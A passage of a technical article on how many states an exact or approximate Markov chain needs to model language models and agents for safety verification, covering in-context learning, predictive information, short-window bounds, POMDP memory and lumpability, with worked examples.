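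Models trained on ordinary text use little of even this capacity. In a test that always supplied the correct preceding tokens, a linear-attention language model copied passages of 2,048 tokens with 56% accuracy, against 95.4% for a softmax model. At 4,096 tokens, it did no better than it did without the source passage. Training on copying raised its accuracy to 99.8% without enlarging the state, but made the model much worse at predicting unseen text. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that ordinary text does little to train recall, since only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare pair that had appeared earlier in the same context. The 2024 comparisons therefore measured the effects of training as well as memory, so they are a poor guide to what a fixed state can do.

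Many recent models combine both kinds of layer instead of choosing one. Three quarters of the attention layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 are linear, and IBM's Granite-4.0-H has four softmax layers among 40. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied how such hybrids look up an entry in an eight-entry dictionary in the prompt. They cut a Qwen3.5 model off after each layer in turn. It did no better than chance until they kept layer 19, a softmax layer, which restored two thirds of its full performance. The linear layers were also necessary. Removing the earliest block of them reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%, and a later block builds the query that the softmax layer uses to search.

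So the hybrids look things up in a cache that grows with the text, and the fixed-state bound applies to their linear layers but not to the whole model. An exact chain for a hybrid that can copy anything in its window needs as many states as one for a pure transformer that can do the same.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) also proves that hybrids are weaker than full transformers, but the result has no practical consequences yet. The task is to apply L functions from the prompt one after another. A transformer with L + 1 softmax layers can do this, but a hybrid with L − 1 softmax layers and even a huge number of linear ones can't if its width (heads × dimension × bits) is at most n^(2^(−4L−2)) for a prompt of n tokens. For L = 2 the exponent is 1/1024, so a model with 32 heads of dimension 128 at 16 bits would meet this condition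 only for prompts longer than about 10^4932 tokens.

### Learning a Markov chain from its own output

Copying needs nearly all the states of the full chain because it depends on every symbol and its position. In-context learning can need far fewer. Suppose a binary Markov chain of order 1 produces the text, and the probabilities that a 0 follows a 0 and that a 0 follows a 1 are both unknown. The model has to predict the next symbol from the first n symbols.

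The best prediction depends only on the current symbol and on how often each transition has occurred. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, give the formula for an alphabet of k symbols. If symbol i has so far led to j on c_ij of N_i occasions, the estimated probability of j after i is

(c_ij + α)/(N_i + kα),

where α describes what the predictor assumes before it has seen any data. The strings 0010 and 0100 both contain one 00, one 01 and one 10, and both end in 0. With α = 1, a 1 comes next with probability (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = ½ in either case, and the predictions for all later symbols agree as well. One state can represent both strings.

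To count the states, divide a string of length n into r runs of equal symbols. It then has r − 1 transitions that change the symbol and n − r that repeat it. Given r, the last symbol determines how many of the changes go from 0 to 1 and how many from 1 to 0. The only open question is how many of the n − r repeats are 00 and how many are 11. This allows n − r + 1 possibilities if both symbols occur, and one if r = 1. Adding these up for r from 1 to n and doubling the total for the two possible last symbols gives

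2·[1 + (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1] = n(n − 1) + 2.

For n = 4 this is 14, compared with 16 strings, because 0010 merges with 0100 and 1101 merges with 1011. The reduction grows quickly with string length.

| Length n | Binary strings | States with counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 382 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 9,902 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 999,002 |

A model checker that follows a run from the first symbol to the hundredth needs the states for all lengths up to 100. There are 333,500 of these, which it can easily handle. But the number keeps growing with length, so no finite set of counts is enough for runs of every length. It also grows faster with larger alphabets. With k symbols there are k(k − 1) unknown probabilities, and the number of states for long strings of length n grows in proportion to n^(k(k−1)), which is n^6 for three symbols.

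Lepage and colleagues tested whether transformers learn this method from next-token prediction alone. They trained small networks on sequences of 1,000 symbols from chains with 30 states and tested them on new chains. Networks trained on few chains memorised them, and narrow networks learned neither the chains nor the method. Sufficiently wide networks trained on enough different chains learned to estimate the probabilities from the context. Training on a single chain also worked if the researchers relabelled its states at random for every sequence.

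These networks still keep every token in their cache, so they can treat 0010 and 0100 differently. If their predictions for the two strings differ even in the sixth decimal place, an exact Markov chain of the network needs a separate state for each string. The count of n(n − 1) + 2 applies to the ideal predictor, which a trained network only approximates.

### Causal states

The count states are examples of causal states. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities to every possible future. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) calls these predictive states and explains that they are the coarsest grouping of pasts that loses no predictive information. The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so the causal states form a Markov chain.

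Two pasts with the same next-symbol probabilities may still need separate states, because they can lead to different probabilities for later symbols. For example, a source might repeatedly produce two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are equal. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. But the third depends on both, so a predictor that used the same state for either value of the first bit would predict the third less accurately.

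A process can have few causal states even if no fixed number of recent symbols determines its future. One of the sources that Riechers and colleagues study always produces an even number of 1s between two 0s. Someone who sees only the last 50 symbols, all of them 1s, can't tell whether a 0 is allowed next. Remembering whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even would be enough to tell.

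Conversely, a finite Markov chain can exactly generate a process that has infinitely many causal states. Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it forever. An observer who predicts the tosses has to keep count of heads and tails, so the number of causal states grows without limit. But a Markov chain with very few states can generate the same sequences with exactly the right probabilities by selecting a coin at the start and tossing it from then on. Such a generator is enough for exact capture in verification, because a model checker computes the probabilities of runs and doesn't have to infer the coin from the tosses. Ruling out an exact finite chain therefore requires a stronger argument, based on how much information passes from the past to the future.

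### Predictive information

Predictive information is the mutual information between the past and the future of a process. It measures how much the first N symbols reduce the uncertainty about all later ones. Riechers and colleagues also express it as a sum of prediction errors. Let h_ℓ be the uncertainty about symbol ℓ for an ideal predictor that has seen the symbols before it, and h the value that h_ℓ approaches in the long run. The predictive information after N symbols is then

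(h_1 − h) + (h_2 − h) + … + (h_N − h),

the total extra loss that the predictor suffers while it is still learning from the context.

In a chain with S states, the past affects the future only through the current state, which can carry at most ln S nats of information. The predictive information of a process with an exact S-state chain therefore never exceeds ln S, even if the states are hidden. In copying, the source string provides L·ln D nats of information about what follows, so again S ≥ D^L.

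Learning unknown probabilities needs less information, but there is no upper limit to it. After N observations, a typical estimate of a probability has an error of about 1/√N, so the data can distinguish about √N different values. Identifying one of √N values takes ln √N = ½·ln N nats. With K unknown parameters, the total is about (K/2)·ln N, a result that Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby published in 2001. Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, derive it in a simpler way. For M past and N future symbols they obtain

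(K/2)·ln(MN/(M + N)),

which approaches (K/2)·ln M as the future becomes longer.

For any fixed number of states S, (K/2)·ln N eventually exceeds ln S, so no finite chain reproduces such a process exactly. To be exact for the first N symbols and their continuation, a chain needs a number of states that grows at least in proportion to N^(K/2). For the binary chain, K is 2, so the minimum grows like N, while the number of count states grows like N². With 20 unknown parameters and 10,000 symbols, the minimum is around 10^40 states, ignoring a constant factor.

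A finite Markov model can get the probability of a bounded property nearly right and still get an expected time completely wrong. For example, if a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the probability that the first n tosses are all heads is 1/(n + 1), and the expected number of tosses until the first tails is infinite. A finite chain can approximate this coin by picking one of 1,000 coins with evenly spaced probabilities between 0 and 1. Under the chain, the probability of ten heads in a row is 0.0905, which is close enough to the true value of 0.0909 for most purposes. But if tails represents a system failure, the chain's expected time to failure is about 7.5 tosses instead of infinite.

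Crutchfield and Marzen attribute the logarithmic growth to non-ergodicity. A non-ergodic source settles on one of several behaviours at the start of a sequence and keeps to it, so no single sequence shows the statistics of the whole source. Collections of text are like this because each document keeps to its language, subject and author. They also mention empirical evidence that the predictive information of natural language grows faster, in proportion to √N. The minimum number of states would then grow faster than any power of N.

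The divergence doesn't occur for a transformer with a fixed window, because the model can't use context beyond that window, so Zekri and colleagues' exact finite chain remains valid. The result applies to an ideal learner that never forgets, and possibly to agents whose notes can grow without limit. Because the divergence is slow, old symbols also add little to prediction. With K unknown parameters, the extra error per symbol after N symbols is about K/(2N), so even a short window can predict well on average.

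### What trained networks compute

Riechers and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictors described above by training transformers on artificial sources for which they could calculate h_ℓ at every position. The networks' loss approached the calculated curves during training. For independent tosses of one coin, context made no difference. For a source of order 5, the loss reached its final value after five symbols, and for the source with even numbers of 1s, it approached its final value exponentially.

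Loss declined more slowly for non-ergodic sources. In one experiment, each training sequence came from one of M coins with evenly spaced biases. As M increases, the theoretical excess loss after ℓ tosses approaches 1/(2ℓ), the derivative of ½·ln ℓ, and the trained networks followed the same pattern. Doubling the context halves the excess but never eliminates it. On a fair coin, the networks' loss first rose, because a few tosses made the coin look biased, and then fell.

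The experiments used small sources and test data of the same kind as the training data. Riechers and colleagues leave other cases to future work. Within these limits, the results support using predictive information to estimate how much a well-trained model gains from context.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal activations of transformers. If a hidden Markov chain generates the data, an ideal observer keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol. Let T^(x) be the table of probabilities of producing symbol x while moving from one hidden state to another. To get the new belief, the observer multiplies the old one by T^(x), then divides the result by the sum of its entries so that the probabilities add up to 1.

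One of the sources Shai and colleagues studied has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal with infinitely many points. They trained a transformer on the source's output and used linear regression to look for the beliefs in the network's 64-dimensional internal vectors. They found a flat projection that closely reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

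The source that emits two random bits and then a third that compares them was a harder test, because many of its 36 beliefs give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's internal vectors matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that affect only predictions of later symbols. Shai and colleagues found these distinctions by combining the vectors from all layers, because the last layer had lost some of them.

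This is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract a small chain from a large network, since the relevant state seems to be there in a simple form. The regression shows that the vectors contain the beliefs, but it doesn't rule out that the rest of each vector affects later output. It also required knowing the correct beliefs in advance, and nobody knows them for ordinary text.

### When one vector is enough

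Other evidence suggests that in-context learning sometimes needs very little state. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave language models a few examples of a simple task, such as naming the capital of a country. They recorded one internal vector from this run, which they call a task vector, and inserted it into a run without examples. The model then performed the task on new inputs with most of the accuracy it had when given the examples.

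This is compatible with the bounds, because the examples only indicate which of its known tasks the model should perform and add no information about capitals. If the model knows M tasks, the examples supply at most ln M nats, however many examples there are. Tasks that depend on unknown probabilities or on the content of the prompt need more.

| What the context supplies | Predictive information after N symbols | States needed at N = 1,000 |
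|---|---|---|
| Which of M known tasks to do | at most ln M | up to 1,000 for M = 1,000 |
| K unknown probabilities | about (K/2)·ln N | of the order of 1,000 for K = 2 |
| A random string to copy, D symbols | N·ln D | about 10^301 for D = 2 |

The first row assumes that the tasks themselves need no further memory.

A single vector can't hold a long prompt. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values, enough to store about 3,700 random tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 with perfect encoding. At the 0.4 bits per number that Lindqvist and Orvieto's layers achieved, it would hold fewer than 100 tokens.

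Zeng and colleagues' experiments with hybrid models suggest how a single vector can appear to carry more information than it does. They took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output of one linear-attention block, at the last position only, from the first prompt into the second. In 97 to 99% of cases, Qwen3.5-9B then answered the first prompt's question. The copied output determined which entry the softmax layer looked up, but the entry was in the second prompt's cache.

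## Keeping only a window of recent history

The simplest way to shrink a chain over contexts is to drop older text. A Markov model of order l keeps only the last l symbols. The exact chain of Zekri and colleagues has this form, with l equal to the full context window. A much shorter window increases average prediction error only a little, but it can give a completely wrong result for a safety property.

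### The short-window theorem

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved a general limit on the loss. Let I be the predictive information of a process, averaged over time. The best model of order l then has an average KL error of at most

I/l,

compared with an ideal predictor that knows the process and has seen its entire past. If the past and future share 5 nats, a window of 500 symbols keeps the average error at or below 0.01 nats. By a standard inequality (Pinsker's), the average total variation distance between the two predictions of the next symbol is then at most √(0.01/2), or about 0.07.

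The proof compares the window model with a block predictor, which starts reading at the beginning of any block of l consecutive symbols. The ideal predictor has also read everything before the block. The block predictor's extra error on a symbol is the information that the earlier text gives about that symbol, beyond what the block predictor has already read. By the chain rule for mutual information, these extra errors add up to the information that the earlier text shares with the whole block, which is at most I. A model with a sliding window of l symbols always has at least as much context as the block predictor, because its window extends back past the start of the block even at the last symbol. Its extra errors over the block therefore also add up to at most I, and their average is at most I/l.

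Intuitively, a symbol that the newcomer predicts badly depends on the earlier text, so the newcomer learns something about that text by seeing the symbol. There are only I nats to learn, so the newcomer can't make many bad predictions.

The bound applies to the best model of order l, which uses the true probability of each symbol given the previous l symbols. Sharan and colleagues show that any other model with the same window has this unavoidable error plus its own error in estimating those probabilities. A transformer given only the last l tokens of a text may well have such an additional error, because it may treat the fragment as the beginning of a document, whereas the best model averages over everything that could have come before.

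The theorem also gives only a weak bound when the context supplies a lot of information. Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, which the model then copies. The prompt shares about 12,200 nats of information with the continuation, so I/l falls to 0.01 only when the window reaches about 1.2 million tokens. If the predictive information of natural language grows like √N, as some evidence suggests, the window has to grow at the same rate to keep the bound constant.

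### The size of the table

If a machine with n hidden states generates the sequence, I is at most ln n, so a window of (ln n)/ε symbols is enough for an average error of ε. This holds even if the machine never forgets its past. Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that repeats one fixed binary string of length n forever. If the string consists of about a million random bits, a stretch of 40 bits has about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring anywhere else in it. Someone who has seen the last 40 bits can therefore almost always work out the position and predict the next bit with certainty.

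For n = 2^20, or about a million hidden states, and an error of 0.01 nats, the theorem gives

l = (20·ln 2)/0.01 ≈ 1,390 symbols.

This window is short by current standards, but with an alphabet of d symbols and a window of length l, the model's table has d^l rows. That is more than 10^417 rows for a binary alphabet and more than 10^7352 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. A model checker could handle the original million-state machine, provided most of the possible transitions have probability zero, but it couldn't handle the window model that approximates it.

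Learning the table from data is just as hard. Sharan and colleagues show that counting what followed each window works if the observed sequence is about d^(c·l) long, for some constant c. In principle, far fewer observations, roughly proportional to n² + nd, are enough to predict accurately. But if a conjecture about the difficulty of certain constraint-satisfaction problems is true, no efficient algorithm can predict accurately for all such machines with much less data than counting needs.

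With limited data, a shorter window can predict better. Basu, Choraria and Varshney (2023), in *Transformers are Universal Predictors*, studied binary data in which each output depends on the last l symbols. They prove that the lowest loss a predictor can reach when it sees only k of these symbols is the uncertainty about the output that remains given those k. In a simulation, the output was 1 if the sum of the last l bits exceeded a threshold. Predictors with shorter windows needed less training data to approach their lowest possible loss, but that loss was higher than for longer windows.

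The window length in the theorem is also close to the best possible. Sharan and colleagues prove that, for some machines with n hidden states, windows shorter than c·(ln n)/ε leave an average error of at least ε, where c is a constant below 1. A simple source of a kind they describe comes very close to the theorem's limit on average error. It emits 990 random bits, repeats the first ten, and starts again with new bits. Assume that every predictor is given the current position in this 1,000-bit cycle. A 989-bit window is one bit too short to include the original of each repeated bit, so the model does no better than chance on those ten bits and loses ln 2 nats on each. Its average error is 0.00693 nats, and the theorem's limit is 0.00694.

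Increasing the window from 1 to 989 bits does not reduce the error for this source, but adding the 990th bit removes it. An exact window model therefore needs a table of 2^990 rows, or about 10^298. A hidden machine only has to store the position in the cycle and ten bits, which takes at most 1,000 × 1,024 states, or about a million.

### Two hidden states and infinite order

The Even process, which always produces an even number of 1s between two 0s, has no exact window of any length. *Exact Synchronization for Finite-State Sources* (2010) gives a machine for it with two hidden states, called A and B here. In state A, the machine emits a 0 with probability p and stays there, or emits a 1 with probability 1 − p and moves to B. In state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. The machine is in A when the number of 1s since the last 0 is even and in B when it is odd.

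A window reveals the state unless it contains only 1s. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) identifies this ambiguity as the reason cutting off the history doesn't work. A longer window makes the ambiguity rarer, but a window of any finite length has a positive probability of containing only 1s.

The case p = ½ shows how small the loss is. In the long run, the machine is in A two thirds of the time. For even l, the window contains only 1s with probability 2^(−l/2), and the best window model then predicts a 0 with probability 1/3. The correct probability is ½ in A and 0 in B. Averaging the KL error over both cases gives 0.174 nats, and the error is zero for every other window. The overall average error is therefore

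0.174·2^(−l/2),

which is 0.00017 nats for a window of 20 symbols and about 5 × 10^−9 for a window of 50. The theorem's bound for 20 symbols, using I ≤ ln 2, is 0.035.

The real process never violates the property that every block of 1s between two 0s has even length. The model with a window of 20 can't track whether the number of 1s in a long block is odd or even, so it ends some long blocks after an odd number. These false violations occur on average once in 7,680 symbols, so a checker that used this model would report that a violation is certain in the long run. With a window of 50 they are much rarer, but the model's probability of an eventual violation is still 1.

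*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) concludes that no finite Markov model generates the Even process and that only a hidden Markov model can represent it with finitely many states. The terms can be confusing because researchers in model checking would call the hidden Markov model a Markov chain too. The paper's claim concerns models whose state is a stretch of recent output. In model checking, a chain's states can be anything, and the output appears in their labels. Three such states are enough to represent the Even process: A after a 0, A after a 1, and B after a 1. A model checker can use this chain to verify the even-length property exactly.

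Window length and number of states thus limit a model's memory in different ways. A window of length l over d symbols can distinguish up to d^l situations, but it can't retain even one bit from before the window. Storing that bit in a hidden state preserves it indefinitely and doubles the number of states.

Infinite order is common among small machines. James, Mahoney and colleagues (2010) enumerated 1,132,613 binary machines with six states and found that 98% had infinite order. Their paper, *The Many Roads to Synchrony*, describes a test for it. The test starts with the set of all states the machine might be in and follows how each symbol changes that set. If some sequence of symbols leads from a set of more than one state back to the same set, the order is infinite. The Even process has infinite order because a 1 leads from {A, B} back to {A, B}. The order depends only on which transitions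 are possible, not on their probabilities.

They add that an observer still identifies the state exponentially fast in most runs, and suggest that the share of sequences that prevent this shrinks toward zero as length increases. That agrees with the error formula for the Even process. Short windows predict such machines well, and the errors occur mostly in rare sequences, which may be the ones a safety engineer is looking for.

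### When the average hides the decision

An average error can also be tiny when the mistake happens in every run. Suppose an agent's run consists of 10,000 tokens. The first token says whether the agent may delete a folder, and is "yes" or "no" with equal probability. The next 9,998 tokens are ordinary work that neither repeats this permission nor depends on it. At the last token, the agent always deletes the folder if the first token was "yes" and keeps it if the first token was "no".

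A model with a 1,000-token window can predict everything perfectly up to the last token. There it has to guess, so it gives "delete" and "keep" a probability of ½ each. The KL error is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, at that one token and zero elsewhere, for an average of

0.693/10,000 ≈ 0.00007 nats.

This is more than 100 times smaller than the error of 0.01 used above, and a tenth of the theorem's bound for such a window. But the real agent never deletes the folder without permission, while the window model does so in half the runs where permission is missing. Extending the window to 9,998 tokens doesn't change this, but adding one bit to the state to record whether permission was given fixes the problem completely.

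In the example, the window model gets the overall rates of permission and deletion right, and its error is entirely in the connection between them. More generally, if a process's statistics don't change over time, the best model of order l reproduces the frequency of every string of up to l + 1 symbols. It therefore gives the correct expected number of times that a short banned phrase occurs in a run of any length. The probability that the phrase occurs at least once can still be wrong, because occurrences may cluster in certain runs for reasons that lie outside the window.

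Sharan and colleagues argue that, where long-range dependencies matter, their theorem is partly a negative result about average error as a measure. A model can score well while ignoring everything beyond a short window, so a good score doesn't show that it has captured the long-range structure. They note that no short segment of a story contains its main message. For other uses, such as financial forecasting, they consider average error appropriate and the theorem good news.

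As an alternative, they suggest evaluating predictions only at selected steps, for instance by testing a model on questions about a text instead of on every word. In the folder example, evaluating only the final decision would show an error of 0.693 nats. Another option is to give more weight to uncommon symbols, so that guessing "the" correctly counts for less. But they think their proof techniques may also extend to measures of this kind. For verification, the relevant steps are those that can change the verdict, and finding them requires some knowledge of the property and the system.

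### How much distant text language models use

The same problem affects attempts to measure how much a language model relies on distant text. Suppose a short window raised a model's loss by 4 nats on each token that completes a rare pair from earlier in the context (1.7% of tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample) and left its loss on other tokens unchanged. The average loss would rise by only 0.068 nats, although the model would have lost most of its ability to repeat unusual names or numbers from earlier in a document.

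Targeted tests are more informative. When Lindqvist and Orvieto's softmax model copied passages of 2,048 tokens, each token it copied was about 2,000 positions back. A window of 1,000 tokens wouldn't have contained that token, and the model would have had to guess it from the surrounding text. The copying test shows that the model can use text that far back when a task requires it, but not how often its ordinary output depends on such text. The ability alone is a problem for a verifier, because an agent's prompt may contain instructions that matter only much later.

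### Acting on a window of observations

So far, the model only had to predict a sequence. An agent also acts on an environment, most of which it can't see. The standard model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the environment has a hidden state. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. A verifier who represents an agent by its last few prompts also has only partial information, since those prompts may leave out files and other parts of the environment.

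An ideal agent would maintain a belief about the hidden state and update it after every step with a rule called a filter. The current belief contains everything in the history that is useful for choosing actions, but there are infinitely many possible beliefs. A finite-window agent instead chooses each action using only the last N observations and actions.

Keeping only the last N steps works well if the filter is stable. In a stable filter, two observers who start with different beliefs but see the same actions and observations come to hold more and more similar beliefs. An agent that keeps only the last N steps can then assume a fixed belief at the start of the window and rely on the observations to correct it. The fixed belief only has to give positive probability to every state that is possible at that point.

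Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, express the loss from using a window in terms of filter stability. Their condition for fast convergence uses the Dobrushin coefficient, which measures how much the rows of a probability table overlap. The overlap of two rows is the sum, over all columns, of the smaller of their two entries, and the coefficient is the smallest overlap between any two rows. It is 1 if all rows are identical and 0 if some pair of rows doesn't overlap at all. In one of their examples, the rows are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0, 1/4). The last two rows overlap least, so the coefficient is their overlap, 1/4.

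Let δ(T) be the coefficient of the environment's transition table under the worst action, and δ(Q) that of the table of observation probabilities. Define

α = (1 − δ(T))·(2 − δ(Q)).

If α is below 1, the expected total variation distance between the two beliefs after n steps is at most α^n. For example, δ(T) = 0.6 and δ(Q) = 0.5 give α = 0.6, so the expected distance after ten steps is at most about 0.006. If δ(T) is above ½, α is below 1 even when the observations are completely uninformative, because the environment itself soon erases the effects of its earlier states.

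Kara and Yüksel then prove that the best window policy has a cost at most K·α^N·β^N higher than the best policy with unlimited memory. Here K is a constant and β is the discount factor, so a cost t steps later is multiplied by β^t. The theorem requires β to be below 1/(4a + 1), where a measures how sensitive the next belief is to the current one. With a = 1, β has to be below 0.2, and a failure ten steps from now counts for at most about a ten-millionth as much as an immediate one, so the guarantee is of little use for failures late in a long run. A second version of the theorem permits larger discount factors, in some cases any value below 1, but it measures the error by the largest gap between beliefs over all sequences of observations, including very unlikely ones.

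The finite model also grows quickly with the length of the window. For a window of N steps, with |Y| possible observations and |U| possible actions, it has up to |Y|^(N+1)·|U|^N states. With ten observations, five actions and a window of five steps, that is up to about 3 billion states.

An agent's environment usually violates the condition on α, which requires that any two states of the environment have some chance of leading to the same next state, whatever the agent does. A file on disk normally stays the same until someone changes it, so two states that differ in the contents of one file will still differ after the next step. Their rows in T therefore have no overlap, so δ(T) is 0 and α is at least 1. Kara and Yüksel point out that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that filters can be stable without it. But if the agent wrote the file before the window began and no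 observation in the window depends on its contents, nothing in the window can correct a wrong belief about it.

### Informative observations

Another approach puts conditions on the observations but not on how the environment changes. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) calls an environment γ-observable if different beliefs about the state always lead to noticeably different observations. More precisely, for any two beliefs, the distance between the resulting distributions over observations must be at least γ times the distance between the beliefs. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies this with γ = ½. The assumption is attractive because an engineer can often improve a system's sensors even when its dynamics are fixed.

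They prove that if one observer starts with the correct belief and another considers all S states equally likely, the expected distance between their beliefs after t steps is at most

S·(1 − γ⁴)^t,

where distance means the sum of the absolute differences, or twice the total variation distance. For a million states and γ = ½, it takes 286 steps to bring this below 0.01. Because S enters the number of steps only through its logarithm, a fairly short window supports nearly optimal actions. Computing such a policy takes time that grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Golowich and colleagues also show that a polynomial-time method is impossible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption in complexity theory.

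An environment can fail to be γ-observable even if every pair of states produces different observations. Suppose the environment consists of two files with one bit each, and at every step the agent sees the contents of one file, chosen at random. Any two of the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11 differ in at least one file, so the agent can tell them apart after a few looks. But the agent could believe that the state is 00 or 11, each with probability ½, or that it is 01 or 10, each with probability ½. Under both beliefs, each file is equally likely to contain 0 or 1, so the next observation has the same distribution, and the environment is not γ-observable for any positive γ. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can take exponential time when only pairs of states are distinguishable, again under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

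*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition. An environment is ρ-decodable if, whatever the hidden state is, it can be guessed correctly from a single observation with probability at least ρ. The two files satisfy this with ρ = ½, since the agent sees one bit and can guess the other by tossing a coin.

If ρ is ½, the chance that none of the last 20 guesses is correct is about one in a million. If the agent knew which guess was correct, it could ignore everything before that guess. It doesn't know, so the planning method of Dobson and colleagues keeps the recent actions, observations and guesses, along with a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess. Rounding these probabilities leaves a finite number of summaries, and the method finds a nearly optimal policy in about the same kind of running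 time as before.

Unlike a window, this summary contains probabilities that can depend on the entire history, and the method doesn't need the filter to forget. Dobson and colleagues construct an environment with S states in which forgetting takes a number of steps proportional to S, although ρ doesn't shrink as S grows. With a million states, a window would have to be on the order of a million steps long before the starting belief stopped mattering, while the summary would still cover only a short recent stretch.

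Neither condition is realistic when the state includes everything on an agent's disk. Observability requires at least as many possible observations as states, but a one-kilobyte tool output has about 2^8,000 possible values, while a one-megabyte code repository has about 2^8,000,000 possible contents. Decodability also fails. With O possible observations and S states, the probabilities of guessing each state correctly add up to at most O, so ρ can't exceed O/S, which is practically zero for the repository.

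These counts include every possible content of the files. Most of those contents will never occur, and most differences among the rest are irrelevant to any given property. If the property depends on only a few facts, such as whether the user has granted permission, the software could display those facts in every prompt. If it does so reliably, the agent can read all their current values from the latest observation, without a window of history.

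## Merging contexts into a few states, and testing the result

When a property depends on only a few facts about the context, abstraction can merge a huge number of contexts into a few dozen states. The resulting chain is reliable only if contexts merged into the same state behave alike from then on.

### Lumpability

A block is a group of merged states. A merging is lumpable if, for any two blocks A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B in one step. The merged process is then a Markov chain whatever state the original chain starts in, and its transition probabilities are these shared totals.

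Suppose an agent is always in one of three states, "planning", "acting" or "failed", and never leaves "failed" once it gets there. An engineer wants to merge "planning" and "acting" into a single state called "working".

| Merging | From "planning" | From "acting" |
|---|---|---|
| Lumpable | planning 0.50, acting 0.48, failed 0.02 | planning 0.90, acting 0.08, failed 0.02 |
| Not lumpable | acting 1.00 | planning 0.96, failed 0.04 |

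In the first agent, both states fail with probability 0.02, so the merged chain stays at "working" with probability 0.98 and gives exact failure probabilities for runs of every length. The second agent can't fail while planning and fails with probability 0.04 while acting. If it starts by planning, it can fail only at even-numbered steps. The label "working" doesn't show whether the next step is even, so the merged process isn't Markov.

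The error from merging can still be small. The second agent's runs last 50 steps on average, so counting failures gives a rate of 0.02 per step. A merged chain with that rate predicts that 13.3% of runs survive 100 steps, while the true share is 13.0%. The agent switches between the two states at every step, so the difference between them averages out within each run.

Merging all three states into one always satisfies lumpability, because the only remaining transition has probability 1. But the merged chain no longer has a separate failure state, so a useful merging must also keep apart states whose labels differ in ways that affect the property being checked.

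The causal states described earlier satisfy the condition by definition, but a trained network's contexts can rarely be merged exactly. Counting transitions can't show that a merging is exact, because a complete history never repeats and so nobody can estimate each history's transition probabilities separately and compare them.

### A state can be good enough without being Markov

For some purposes, a weaker condition than lumpability is enough. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) studies agents that choose actions to collect rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), a POMDP whose state the agent can see.

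Suppose we assign every history to one of a few states. For each state and action, we average the transition probabilities over all histories in that state, using any weights. This always produces a small MDP, even if the merged process is far from Markov. Hutter proves that the solution of the small MDP approximately solves the original problem as long as the original solution is approximately a function of the merged states. It follows that the number of states needed has an upper limit that is the same for all problems.

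The same reasoning works for the failure probability of an agent with fixed behaviour. Let x(h) be the probability that a run with history h ever fails, and suppose that x(h) has the same value f(s) for all histories in state s. Then, for each of these histories,

f(s) = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | h)·f(s′).

Averaging over the histories replaces P(s′ | h) with its average, p(s′ | s), and leaves everything else unchanged. The result is the equation that a model checker solves for the averaged chain. If that chain is certain to end in success or failure, the equation has only one solution, so the checker returns the correct probability.

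Suppose an agent has to fetch a file from one of two equally reliable servers, A or B, and the user chooses which. A chain that omits this choice goes from "ready" to A or B with probability ½ each. This merging isn't lumpable, because the real next step depends on the user's choice. The chain's failure probability is still right, because runs fail equally often with either choice. But the chain would be wrong about the property "never connects to a server that the user did not name", much as the short window was wrong about the folder deleted without permission.

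For verification, merged contexts only need to have the same chance of violating the property. But the checker is supposed to compute that chance, so it isn't known beforehand. An engineer may sometimes be able to justify the merging from the system's design, but recorded runs alone may be misleading.

### A hidden flag

Suppose half of an agent's runs start with a flag stored in a file, and the flag never appears in the recorded steps. Runs with the flag fail with probability 0.1 at each step, and runs without it fail with probability 0.001. Every step before a failure looks the same in both kinds of run, so an engineer labels all of these steps "working".

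The engineer records 1,000 runs of up to 20 steps each. On average, 449 runs fail and the runs total 14,298 steps. The fitted chain has a single working state, with a failure rate of 449/14,298, or 0.031 per step.

| | One-state chain | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of surviving 7 steps | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Probability of surviving 20 steps | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Probability of surviving 200 steps | 0.002 | 0.41 |
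| Average number of steps until failure | 32 | 505 |

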